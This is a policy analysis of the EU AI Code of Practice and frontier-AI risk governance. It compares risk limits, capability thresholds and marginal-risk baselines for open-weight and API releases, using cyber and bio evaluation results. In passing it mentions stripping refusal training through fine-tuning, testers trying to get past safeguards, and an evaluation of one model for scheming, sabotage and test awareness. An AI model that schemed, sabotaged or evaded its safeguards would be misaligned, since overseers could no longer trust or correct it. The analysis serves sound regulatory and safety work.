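The developer has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

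The comparison works best within one company's range of models. Suppose an API provider has an accepted model and trains a smaller, cheaper version with the same filters and account checks. The provider knows everything about the older model, the new model's scores are probably lower, and little else has changed.

A rival's open-weight model seldom works as a reference, even though anyone can inspect its weights. The Chapter assumes that a developer has sufficient knowledge of its own models and of models for which it has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment itself. Besides the weights, that information includes the training data, the details of the safety training and the results of internal tests, which a developer usually can't see for a rival's model. The developer could still try to prove that it knows enough, but the gaps would require a wider safety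 margin.

The other conditions are also hard to meet. An open-weight model released before July 2025 meets the first condition automatically, but a new frontier model will usually outscore it. A more recent reference model needs a completed assessment and a Model Report, and a developer that hasn't signed the Code hasn't committed to producing either. A signatory that published its training data and test results along with the weights would come closest to providing a reference model that others could use.

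This is much stricter than the exemption in Commitment 6, which doesn't require the more capable downloadable model to be safe or well understood. A developer can therefore be exempt from securing its weights because of a rival's open-weight release, but still need to have outsiders test its model.

Changing how a model is released can also make it fail the comparison. If the API provider in the earlier example published the weights of its accepted model, the benchmark scores would stay the same. But users could fine-tune the model, which would create a new way for harm to occur, and they would no longer have to get past the provider's filters. The open-weight version would probably fail the first and third tests against the API version. A company that put an accepted open-weight model behind an API with extra filters, however, would have a strong case.

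A developer whose model passes need not have it externally evaluated before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model passes for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The developer must still give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison, and must still have safety mitigations, monitoring and incident reporting.

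A reference model can lose its status, for instance when an incident gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another reference or complete all the work it skipped. Unlike an API provider, an open-weight developer can't add safeguards or withdraw the model in the meantime, so the late evaluation might reveal a danger that the developer could have dealt with only before release. Open-weight developers therefore have good reason to commission an outside evaluation even when the Chapter excuses them from it.

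### Fixed duties that fall unevenly

Several duties apply to all signatories and have few exceptions:

- **Model Reports.** The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing about the model has changed.
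- **External evaluators.** Qualified outsiders must test the model before release unless it is similarly safe or safer, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.
- **Incident reports.** An initial report is due within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as serious damage to property.

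The incident deadlines are the same for everyone, but they run only from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. An API provider may find the evidence in its own logs, and an on-premises supplier can require its customers by contract to notify it of incidents. An open-weight developer may learn about an attack from the news, or never learn that its model was involved. The Chapter requires developers to check sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, but an open-weight developer will probably still file fewer reports for the same amount of harm. The AI Office therefore shouldn't take a low count as a sign of safety.

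Reports also have to describe the inputs that led to the harm, to the best of the developer's knowledge. An API provider that keeps logs can look these inputs up, but an open-weight developer will often have to record that it doesn't know them.

Open-weight developers can give outside evaluators access more easily. After release, signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and one accepted way is to make the weights available for download. An API provider has to set up accounts and select applicants. Both must also offer evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, which an open-weight developer might not want to publish.

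Corrective action is hardest for open-weight developers. If a model's risks become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". The second draft limited its equivalent plan for taking a model out of use to models that were "not openly released". The final text has no such limit, but developers can't recall a model once people have copies of the weights. The only sensible way for an open-weight developer to comply is to foresee and address unacceptable risks before release, with a larger safety margin than an API provider would need.

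The rules on updates create more work for API providers than for developers who publish weights. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the provider has to finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Published weights don't change, but their developer may still have to revise its report because of new tools or other people's modifications.

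### The dispute over prescriptive drafting

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already called an outcome-based approach to safety mitigations "likely most effective" because a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even counterproductive. For security, it instead listed many required practices and proposed numerical targets, such as specified controls on 100% of the access points to unreleased weights.

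*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures". It argued that targets for engineering hours would lock in current ways of assessing risk and discourage developers from automating them. It also called for risk-based security rules, no fixed six-monthly assessments and more freedom in how developers use external evaluators.

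The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) accepted the point on security. It replaced the required practices with a goal, level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and kept the practices as illustrations. SL3 is meant to stop well-resourced non-state attackers. The draft also confirmed that developers need not use any particular monitoring technique, such as logging, and could choose methods that suited their business model.

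They also removed the numerical targets, but largely because they thought developers could game many of them by meeting the number without reducing the risk. Outcome standards can have the same problem, since developers can game a badly chosen measure of risk just as easily as a count of engineering hours. They still kept the principle that measures should be specific, so that developers clearly understand how to meet them.

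The changes didn't settle the argument. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* still found provisions "overly complex, inflexible". Twelve digital-industry associations called the draft encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. By contrast, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act were alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their complaint was about which risks developers must consider, and a developer could be required to consider every risk while remaining completely free to choose its safeguards.

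Industry's case was strongest on safeguards and security practices, where methods change quickly and companies' systems differ. It was weaker on reports and external evaluators. If developers may choose their own safeguards, the AI Office can no longer check them against a list, so it needs reports and outside tests to learn whether those safeguards work.

The final text roughly follows this division. It changed the security practices from illustrations to defaults that a developer must adopt or replace, and it let developers define their own Security Goal above a minimum instead of naming SL3. It kept external evaluation, with the two exceptions, and restored the requirement to update the reports on each company's most capable models every six months. The third draft had left out that requirement after industry complained about paperwork.

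## Writing the safety outcome as a risk limit

The Code allows a developer to release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Other industries often set a numerical limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

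In 2024, AI companies did not appear to have limits like these. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that this was still the most common approach. A review of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk limits in numbers. That developer had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk.

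A regulator that wants a numerical limit also has to specify which harms count and over what period. The more narrowly it defines the harm, the lower the limit should be. US rules for rocket launches once set limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later set a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. Similarly, a limit on each AI model release does not cap the total risk from successive releases, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to substantial ones.

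Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to show what the limit for AI should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Three ways to write the limit

The table shows how a regulator might write a limit on cyber attacks in each of three forms.

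| Form | Illustrative wording | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-harm limit | The release must not add more than a stated sum to expected yearly losses from cyber attacks | Past losses, success in simulated attacks, how often attackers get past safeguards |
| Scenario limit | The release must not enable a small group without expert skills to take over a typical company's network | How far novices get with the model and without it |
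| Capability threshold | A model that can complete a specified simulated attack needs extra safeguards before release | Success rate under fixed test conditions |

An expected-harm limit is the most direct outcome standard, because it concerns the harm itself and uses the same unit for every release method. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm for each type of attack as

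expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. They add up the extra harm from AI across ten types of attack, then multiply it by an exposure factor for the release method. The factor is 1 for a public API and 2 for open weights. For an API restricted to vetted customers it runs from 0.001 for unskilled attackers to 0.09 for hostile states, which are much harder to screen out. They give no factor for on-premises supply.

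They applied this to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. They estimate that such a model would add about $68 billion a year in harm if offered through a public API. Their reference point of $1 billion comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. However, the SB 53 figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total.

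Few of these inputs are measurements. The calculation starts from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves, and they assume that AI doesn't help defenders. A more serious problem is that 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks. By their figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models too, and would do little to single out models that can break into networks. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to set a limit.

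Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked probabilities and help others trace how a developer reached its estimate.

A scenario limit avoids most of this arithmetic. Testers can act out part of the scenario, for instance by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and comparing how far each gets. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Anthropic's own wording covers models that would "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds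 to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anterola and colleagues report that the company found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 met that description. A sensible test for such wording, from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, is that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same answer.

Scenario limits can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies tend to consider whether harm is possible but neglect how likely it is, even though attackers may not have access to the model. Because access depends on the release method, a scenario limit has to refer to people who could realistically access the model in the form its developer plans to release.

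A capability threshold is the easiest of the three to test. Anterola and colleagues suggest requiring extra safeguards once a model completes the simulated network attack even once, which no model had done before 2026. The regulator has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because a small number leaves the true success rate uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The regulator also has to fix how much computation the model may use, because success rates keep rising as testers allow more. Computation also matters for comparing release methods, since an API provider, unlike an open-weight developer, can cap each customer's use.

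The main weakness of capability thresholds is that capability is only a stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that these thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who is trying to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits and capability thresholds together. The developer or regulator first sets a risk limit, then models the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, and then works out the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That capability becomes the threshold for everyday decisions. Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform the threshold but not to determine it.

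### Measure 4.1 and the safety margin

The EU has made capability thresholds the standard form. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code published by the European Commission, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer may add risk estimates or the model's behavioural tendencies to the definition. For risks other than the four that the Code names, it can use another criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

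The developer must justify in its Framework why these tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. A developer can therefore comply without stating a numerical risk limit.

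When it applies the tiers, the developer must leave a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have missed some of its abilities
- people may get round the safeguards or switch them off

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or vary it by release method, but the last item depends on how the developer releases the model, because people with the weights can remove the refusal training in private. The first item does too, because an API provider can retest its model before each upgrade, while other people can improve an open-weight model without telling its developer. An open-weight developer should therefore leave a wider margin, which means stopping at a lower capability where capability defines the tiers. Measure 4.1 therefore already leads to different ceilings for different release methods, without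 a special rule for open weights.

Its larger weakness is that each developer chooses its own level. Two signatories could set very different tiers and both comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons. Company policies on cyber attacks show how much these levels can differ. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy required safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any restriction on Mythos Preview was the company's own choice, although that model did better in the simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues would fix this with a common minimum that companies could exceed. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit itself, and companies do have strong incentives to judge their own risks acceptable.

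### Meta's outcome-based framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, is the clearest attempt by a developer to start from outcomes. Meta lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent, because it expects these to change less over time than its models' abilities. For each one, it writes threat scenarios, works out which abilities a model would need to make them happen, and tests for those abilities. One of its outcomes is the spread of known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small cell gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work.

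Meta sets a scenario limit on residual risk. It rates a model "high" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, and will deploy such a model only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its standards apply to all its frontier deployments, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models".

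The scenarios stay the same, but the tests depend on the release method. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it prompts, including prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. For open weights, Meta also considers attackers who can train the model further, and it trains the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the greatest capability anyone could draw from it. It does the same for an API that offers fine-tuning. This is sensible because the strength of the test then depends on what attackers can do with the model, whatever the release is called.

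The release method can also change a model's rating. Meta rates a model "critical", its top category, if the model could uniquely enable a scenario and nothing can mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. The same model could therefore be "high" behind an API with good filters and "critical" as a download.

The framework is weaker on what counts as passing. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as "a material factor", which is hardly more precise. The 2025 version used the stricter phrase "uniquely enable", so more models should now reach the "high" category. But the consequence has changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so much depends on how Meta judges those mitigations. In its example for biological weapons, Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time under a typical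 range of attacks. Meta says it may raise these figures where the risk is greater. Even so, 40% would be a low bar for an API, and refusal scores are weak evidence of how safe an open-weight model is.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI thresholds

The social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI take a different approach in their 2026 framework, which lowers the threshold for open weights. Tse and colleagues borrow a set of "red lines", meaning unacceptable outcomes, from an earlier framework for advanced AI in general. They then judge how close a model comes to these lines on four dimensions:

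- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and under what oversight. An API provider can impose the same conditions on everyone, while people can run open weights in almost any setting.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause the harm. Publishing the weights exposes the model to everyone at once, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI developer.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible. For a closed model this means the system as the provider runs it, with its safeguards in place. For open weights it means the most that a well-resourced group could extract by fine-tuning.
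- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because DNA suppliers screen their orders. Open weights can improve resilience by giving defenders tools they can adapt and run themselves.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a proprietary one, because more people can misuse it and nobody oversees how they run it.

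They don't say how much lower. They recommend one overall judgement across the four dimensions rather than a separate test for each, so two careful evaluators could easily disagree about the same model. Resilience is especially hard to judge. As defences improve, a model that is too dangerous today may become acceptable, and Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models could rise over time as their users find and report threats. But a developer can't withdraw the weights if the expected defences never arrive, so it would be safer to count only defences that already exist.

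The framework then sorts models into zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving access to vetted researchers or offering an API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The yellow zone is the most useful part for a common standard because it gives developers a reason to consider another release method when the risk under one is unacceptable.

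Lowering the threshold and testing a fine-tuned version of the model, as Meta does, overlap because both allow for the loss of safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend both, but they define the lower threshold for the model as released, with its refusals intact. If testers compare a fine-tuned model's score with that lower threshold, they count the loss of safeguards twice. The wider range of attackers might still justify lowering the threshold, but by less. Regulators therefore need to specify which version of the model a threshold applies to.

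### Whether a lower threshold is a stricter rule

A lower capability threshold for open weights can express exactly the same risk limit. Let L be the limit on expected harm, H(c) the harm from a model of capability c on a public API, and s the exposure factor for the release method. A release is within the limit if

s × H(c) ≤ L, or equivalently H(c) ≤ L / s

Since harm rises with capability, a higher exposure factor means a lower maximum capability. L is the same for every developer.

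The same reasoning gives an API for vetted customers a higher threshold than one open to the public. Vetting makes the biggest difference in the estimates by Anterola and colleagues. Open weights have twice the exposure of a public API, but restricting an API to vetted customers cuts the expected harm about 200-fold. If those figures are roughly right, a company that sells a powerful model to anyone with a credit card is much closer in risk to an open-weight developer than to a supplier that vets its customers. But the factors are guesses, and a regulator that wrote them into law would give them too much authority.

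Open-weight developers could reasonably object that this rule would be stricter for them in practice. They would have to release weaker models than their closed competitors, and they couldn't compensate by adding filters or account checks. A fixed threshold could also permanently exclude them from the frontier, and this could happen soon because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

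The release method also may not predict harm well enough to justify different thresholds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists several questions as often unresolved, including whether capability predicts harm better than release format and whether access controls stop the most worrying attackers. It calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models may warrant different treatment if people already have substitutes for one of them, or if one helps defenders more. Tse and colleagues concede that gatekeeping by closed providers can fail too.

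These are good arguments against a flat reduction for every model with published weights, but not against the principle. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. A threshold could work this way if it were a presumption that developers could rebut. An open-weight developer might show that its model lacks the dangerous knowledge and that fine-tuning does not restore it. An API provider that barely vets its customers, or lets them fine-tune without supervision, should lose the higher threshold. Without a stated risk limit and a chance to rebut the presumption, the lower threshold would just be a stricter rule for open-weight models.

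A government might also decide that the benefits of open weights justify more risk from them. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator can set a looser limit for an activity with greater benefits. The government would do this by raising L for open-weight models, so the limit would no longer be the same for every release method.

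## Choosing what to compare the model with

A limit on marginal risk restricts how much danger a release adds to an existing situation, so whoever applies it has to choose that baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this kind of limit when AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyber attacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own.

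The choice of comparison can decide the result, since a model that looks dangerous compared with an internet search may look harmless compared with an open-weight model released last month.

### The six steps of marginal-risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse:

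1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and their method.
2. **Existing risk.** Work out how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences.
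5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how defenders could respond to the added risk, including with AI.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** Write down what the conclusion depends on.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on their own systems, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photo-editing software had long made these images possible, but users could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone. Victims had already been harmed, and defence looked difficult.

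They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but they could not show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk. For instance, researchers might find that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information is online.

The procedure does not determine whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues note that it includes no method for weighing benefits against risks and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

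Kapoor and colleagues' answer on software vulnerabilities is now out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. That model is closed, but open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. Under the sixth step, Kapoor and colleagues had recorded their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so readers can see why the conclusion no longer holds.

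Developers have been slow to adopt the procedure. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. Researchers have made more progress on the second step, producing numerical estimates of the existing risk.

### The NTIA report

The idea entered US policy through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. President Biden had ordered a report on models with widely available weights, and the agency received 332 public comments before it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

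1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
2. The risk is greater than that from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the report's scope, such as much smaller ones.
3. Future open-weight models would add to the risk from those already published.

These conditions suited NTIA's task of deciding whether open-weight models needed their own restrictions, but they don't suit a standard that covers every release method. If an API model and an open-weight model were equally likely to help someone build a weapon, the first condition would put the marginal risk at zero, however dangerous both were. NTIA saw this problem and wrote that risks from both open and closed models should be managed. It also warned that distributing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

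NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be needed. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, especially on how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones. It worried that proof of a danger might otherwise emerge only after a developer had published the weights.

NTIA's advice has lasted better than its findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same department as NTIA, now tests leading open-weight models. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model but behind the leading American ones. But NTIA's finding that no model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet describes the models of 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's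 August 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. High test scores don't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon, but they are a good reason to repeat the 2024 comparison with the internet.

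### Four baselines

The table applies four baselines to one invented case, in which 30% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory-planning task with a new open-weight model.

| Baseline | Success with baseline tools | Added by the new model | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 20 points | The model's whole contribution |
| Existing open-weight models | 28% | 2 points | What it adds to models that anyone can download |
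| All available models | 34% | None | What it adds to everything attackers can use today |
| A fixed past date, here 2023 | 15% | 15 points | How far the risk has risen since that date |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that company policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers state which one they used. In the paper, a "pre-AI" baseline can be either a world without modern AI or one with only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

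One baseline is what would happen without AI. For some tasks, testers can estimate this by giving one group of people internet access but no AI. For whole scenarios, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from how often similar events have happened, then adjusts the estimates using case studies and expert review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks such as ransomware against a small company, then estimates how much risk AI would add if every attacker used it fully. The baseline becomes harder to estimate as AI spreads, because recent crime figures already include attacks that used it. It also has little meaning for loss of control over an AI system, which could not happen without AI.

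**Existing open-weight models** are the natural comparison for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, and anyone can download them to check the results. However, using them as the baseline means accepting the risk from every earlier release, including any that should never have happened.

**All available models.** This baseline comes closest to the choice an attacker faces. It should include closed models only as attackers can reach them, with their safeguards on. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that those safeguards always work, so testers should try to get past them. Published capability scores can be misleading as a baseline. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, they compared it with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were disabled. That is a sensible way to compare ability, but a developer that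 used those scores as its baseline would make its own release look safer than it is.

**A fixed past date.** Only this baseline and the first one stay the same as models improve. One advantage of a past date is that testers can still run the tools of the time, if someone has kept them. Open-weight models from 2023 remain available, but companies regularly retire closed ones. Defences change too, so a developer should count improvements in them since the chosen date as well as new dangers.

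### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines compared its open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, with existing open-weight models when it assessed the risk of releasing them. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its July 2026 account of the assessment, neither model is among the most capable in the world, so the main question was whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" to what open-weight models already posed. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility could make a harmful ability easier to use.

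The internal tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber attacks, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model used software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

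Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

| Tester | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that broke the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

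Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. In some areas, they found instead that the model's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of such models. This is much less reassuring, because users can remove the safeguards from all these models.

To test the effect of removing safeguards, the company separately fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models at least as strong in these areas and defenders already had to cope with them.

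This is a more complete argument than a table of refusal scores, and it follows several of the six steps. Its weakest part is the word "material", because the company's account gives no figure for how large an increase would have stopped the release and no scores to show how close Inkling came. The fine-tuning also trained the models only to comply, which is a weaker test than training them on the dangerous subject itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The company concludes that the risk from Inkling is similar to that from other open-weight models, which doesn't establish that the risk is low or acceptable.

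Thinking Machines accepts that the argument will not always hold. It expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier, and it has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one release stage to the next.

### How quickly the open-weight baseline moves

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI looked for the closed model that each open-weight model matched and counted the months between their releases.

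It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with no security training to those for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a lag of five months.

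The other test was the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

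The baseline rose again within weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights, as TechInformed confirms. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of the simulated attack, against 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models were still well ahead, averaging 28.5 steps. On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

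Suppose a developer had trained an open-weight model that reached step 16 on average. In June, it would have been five steps ahead of the strongest open-weight model and might have needed a long review. By August, after Moonshot published Kimi K3, it would have been one step behind Kimi K3 and could have passed without a long review. Its abilities and the number of companies it could attack would have stayed the same.

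An assessment should state the date of its baseline and the models in it. If the limit uses a current baseline, the developer has to repeat the comparison just before release, because the earlier one may be out of date. Repeating it usually helps the developer, because the open-weight baseline almost never falls. Once people have copies of a strong model, it stays in the baseline even if its developer regrets the release.

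AISI draws a more useful lesson from the lag, which is that if today's best closed models preview what people will be able to download in four to seven months, defenders with early access to them have that long to prepare. Withholding a dangerous model can also help people who are repairing vulnerable software, even if a comparable open model appears a few months later.

### How small increases accumulate

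A moving baseline can let risk grow without limit even if every developer passes the test. Suppose that a rule allows each new release to raise risk by up to 10% over the last one. If risk starts at R₀, then after n releases it is

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

After seven releases, risk is 1.1⁷ = 1.95 times its starting level, nearly double, although no release broke the rule. The releases could come from seven different companies, each of which could correctly say that it had added very little.

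If the rule instead used the starting level as a fixed baseline and capped risk at 50% above it, the fourth release would pass at 1.46 times the baseline and the fifth would fail at 1.61 times.

The 10% is only an example, and real releases are less regular. Many models are weaker than ones already available and add almost no risk. Better defences can also reduce risk, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. But the same report warns that repeatedly accepting small marginal risks could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, so companies or regulators need a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they use marginal comparisons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is firmer about open weights and calls it a slippery slope to judge each release against the developer's previous one.

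Measurement error makes the problem worse. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack, for example, are far too few to reveal a 10% difference between two models. A developer that finds its model "comparable" to the baseline may have run too few tests to detect an increase. The developer should have to show that any increase is below a stated size, which takes more tests than finding no apparent difference.

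Rules about how much testing a model needs can drift in the same way. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. This saves effort on weak models, but as the closed frontier advances, a model with fixed abilities will qualify for lighter measures without becoming any less dangerous. They partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release.

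A regulator can avoid most of these problems by using two baselines. It would set the risk limit against a fixed date or a world without AI, so that it can still see the total added risk. It would use current models as the baseline when judging how much difference a particular decision makes, such as whether delaying one release would protect anyone.

### Company clauses about rivals' releases

Some companies have written a moving baseline into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table gives the wording in force in October 2025.

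| Company | Date of policy | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
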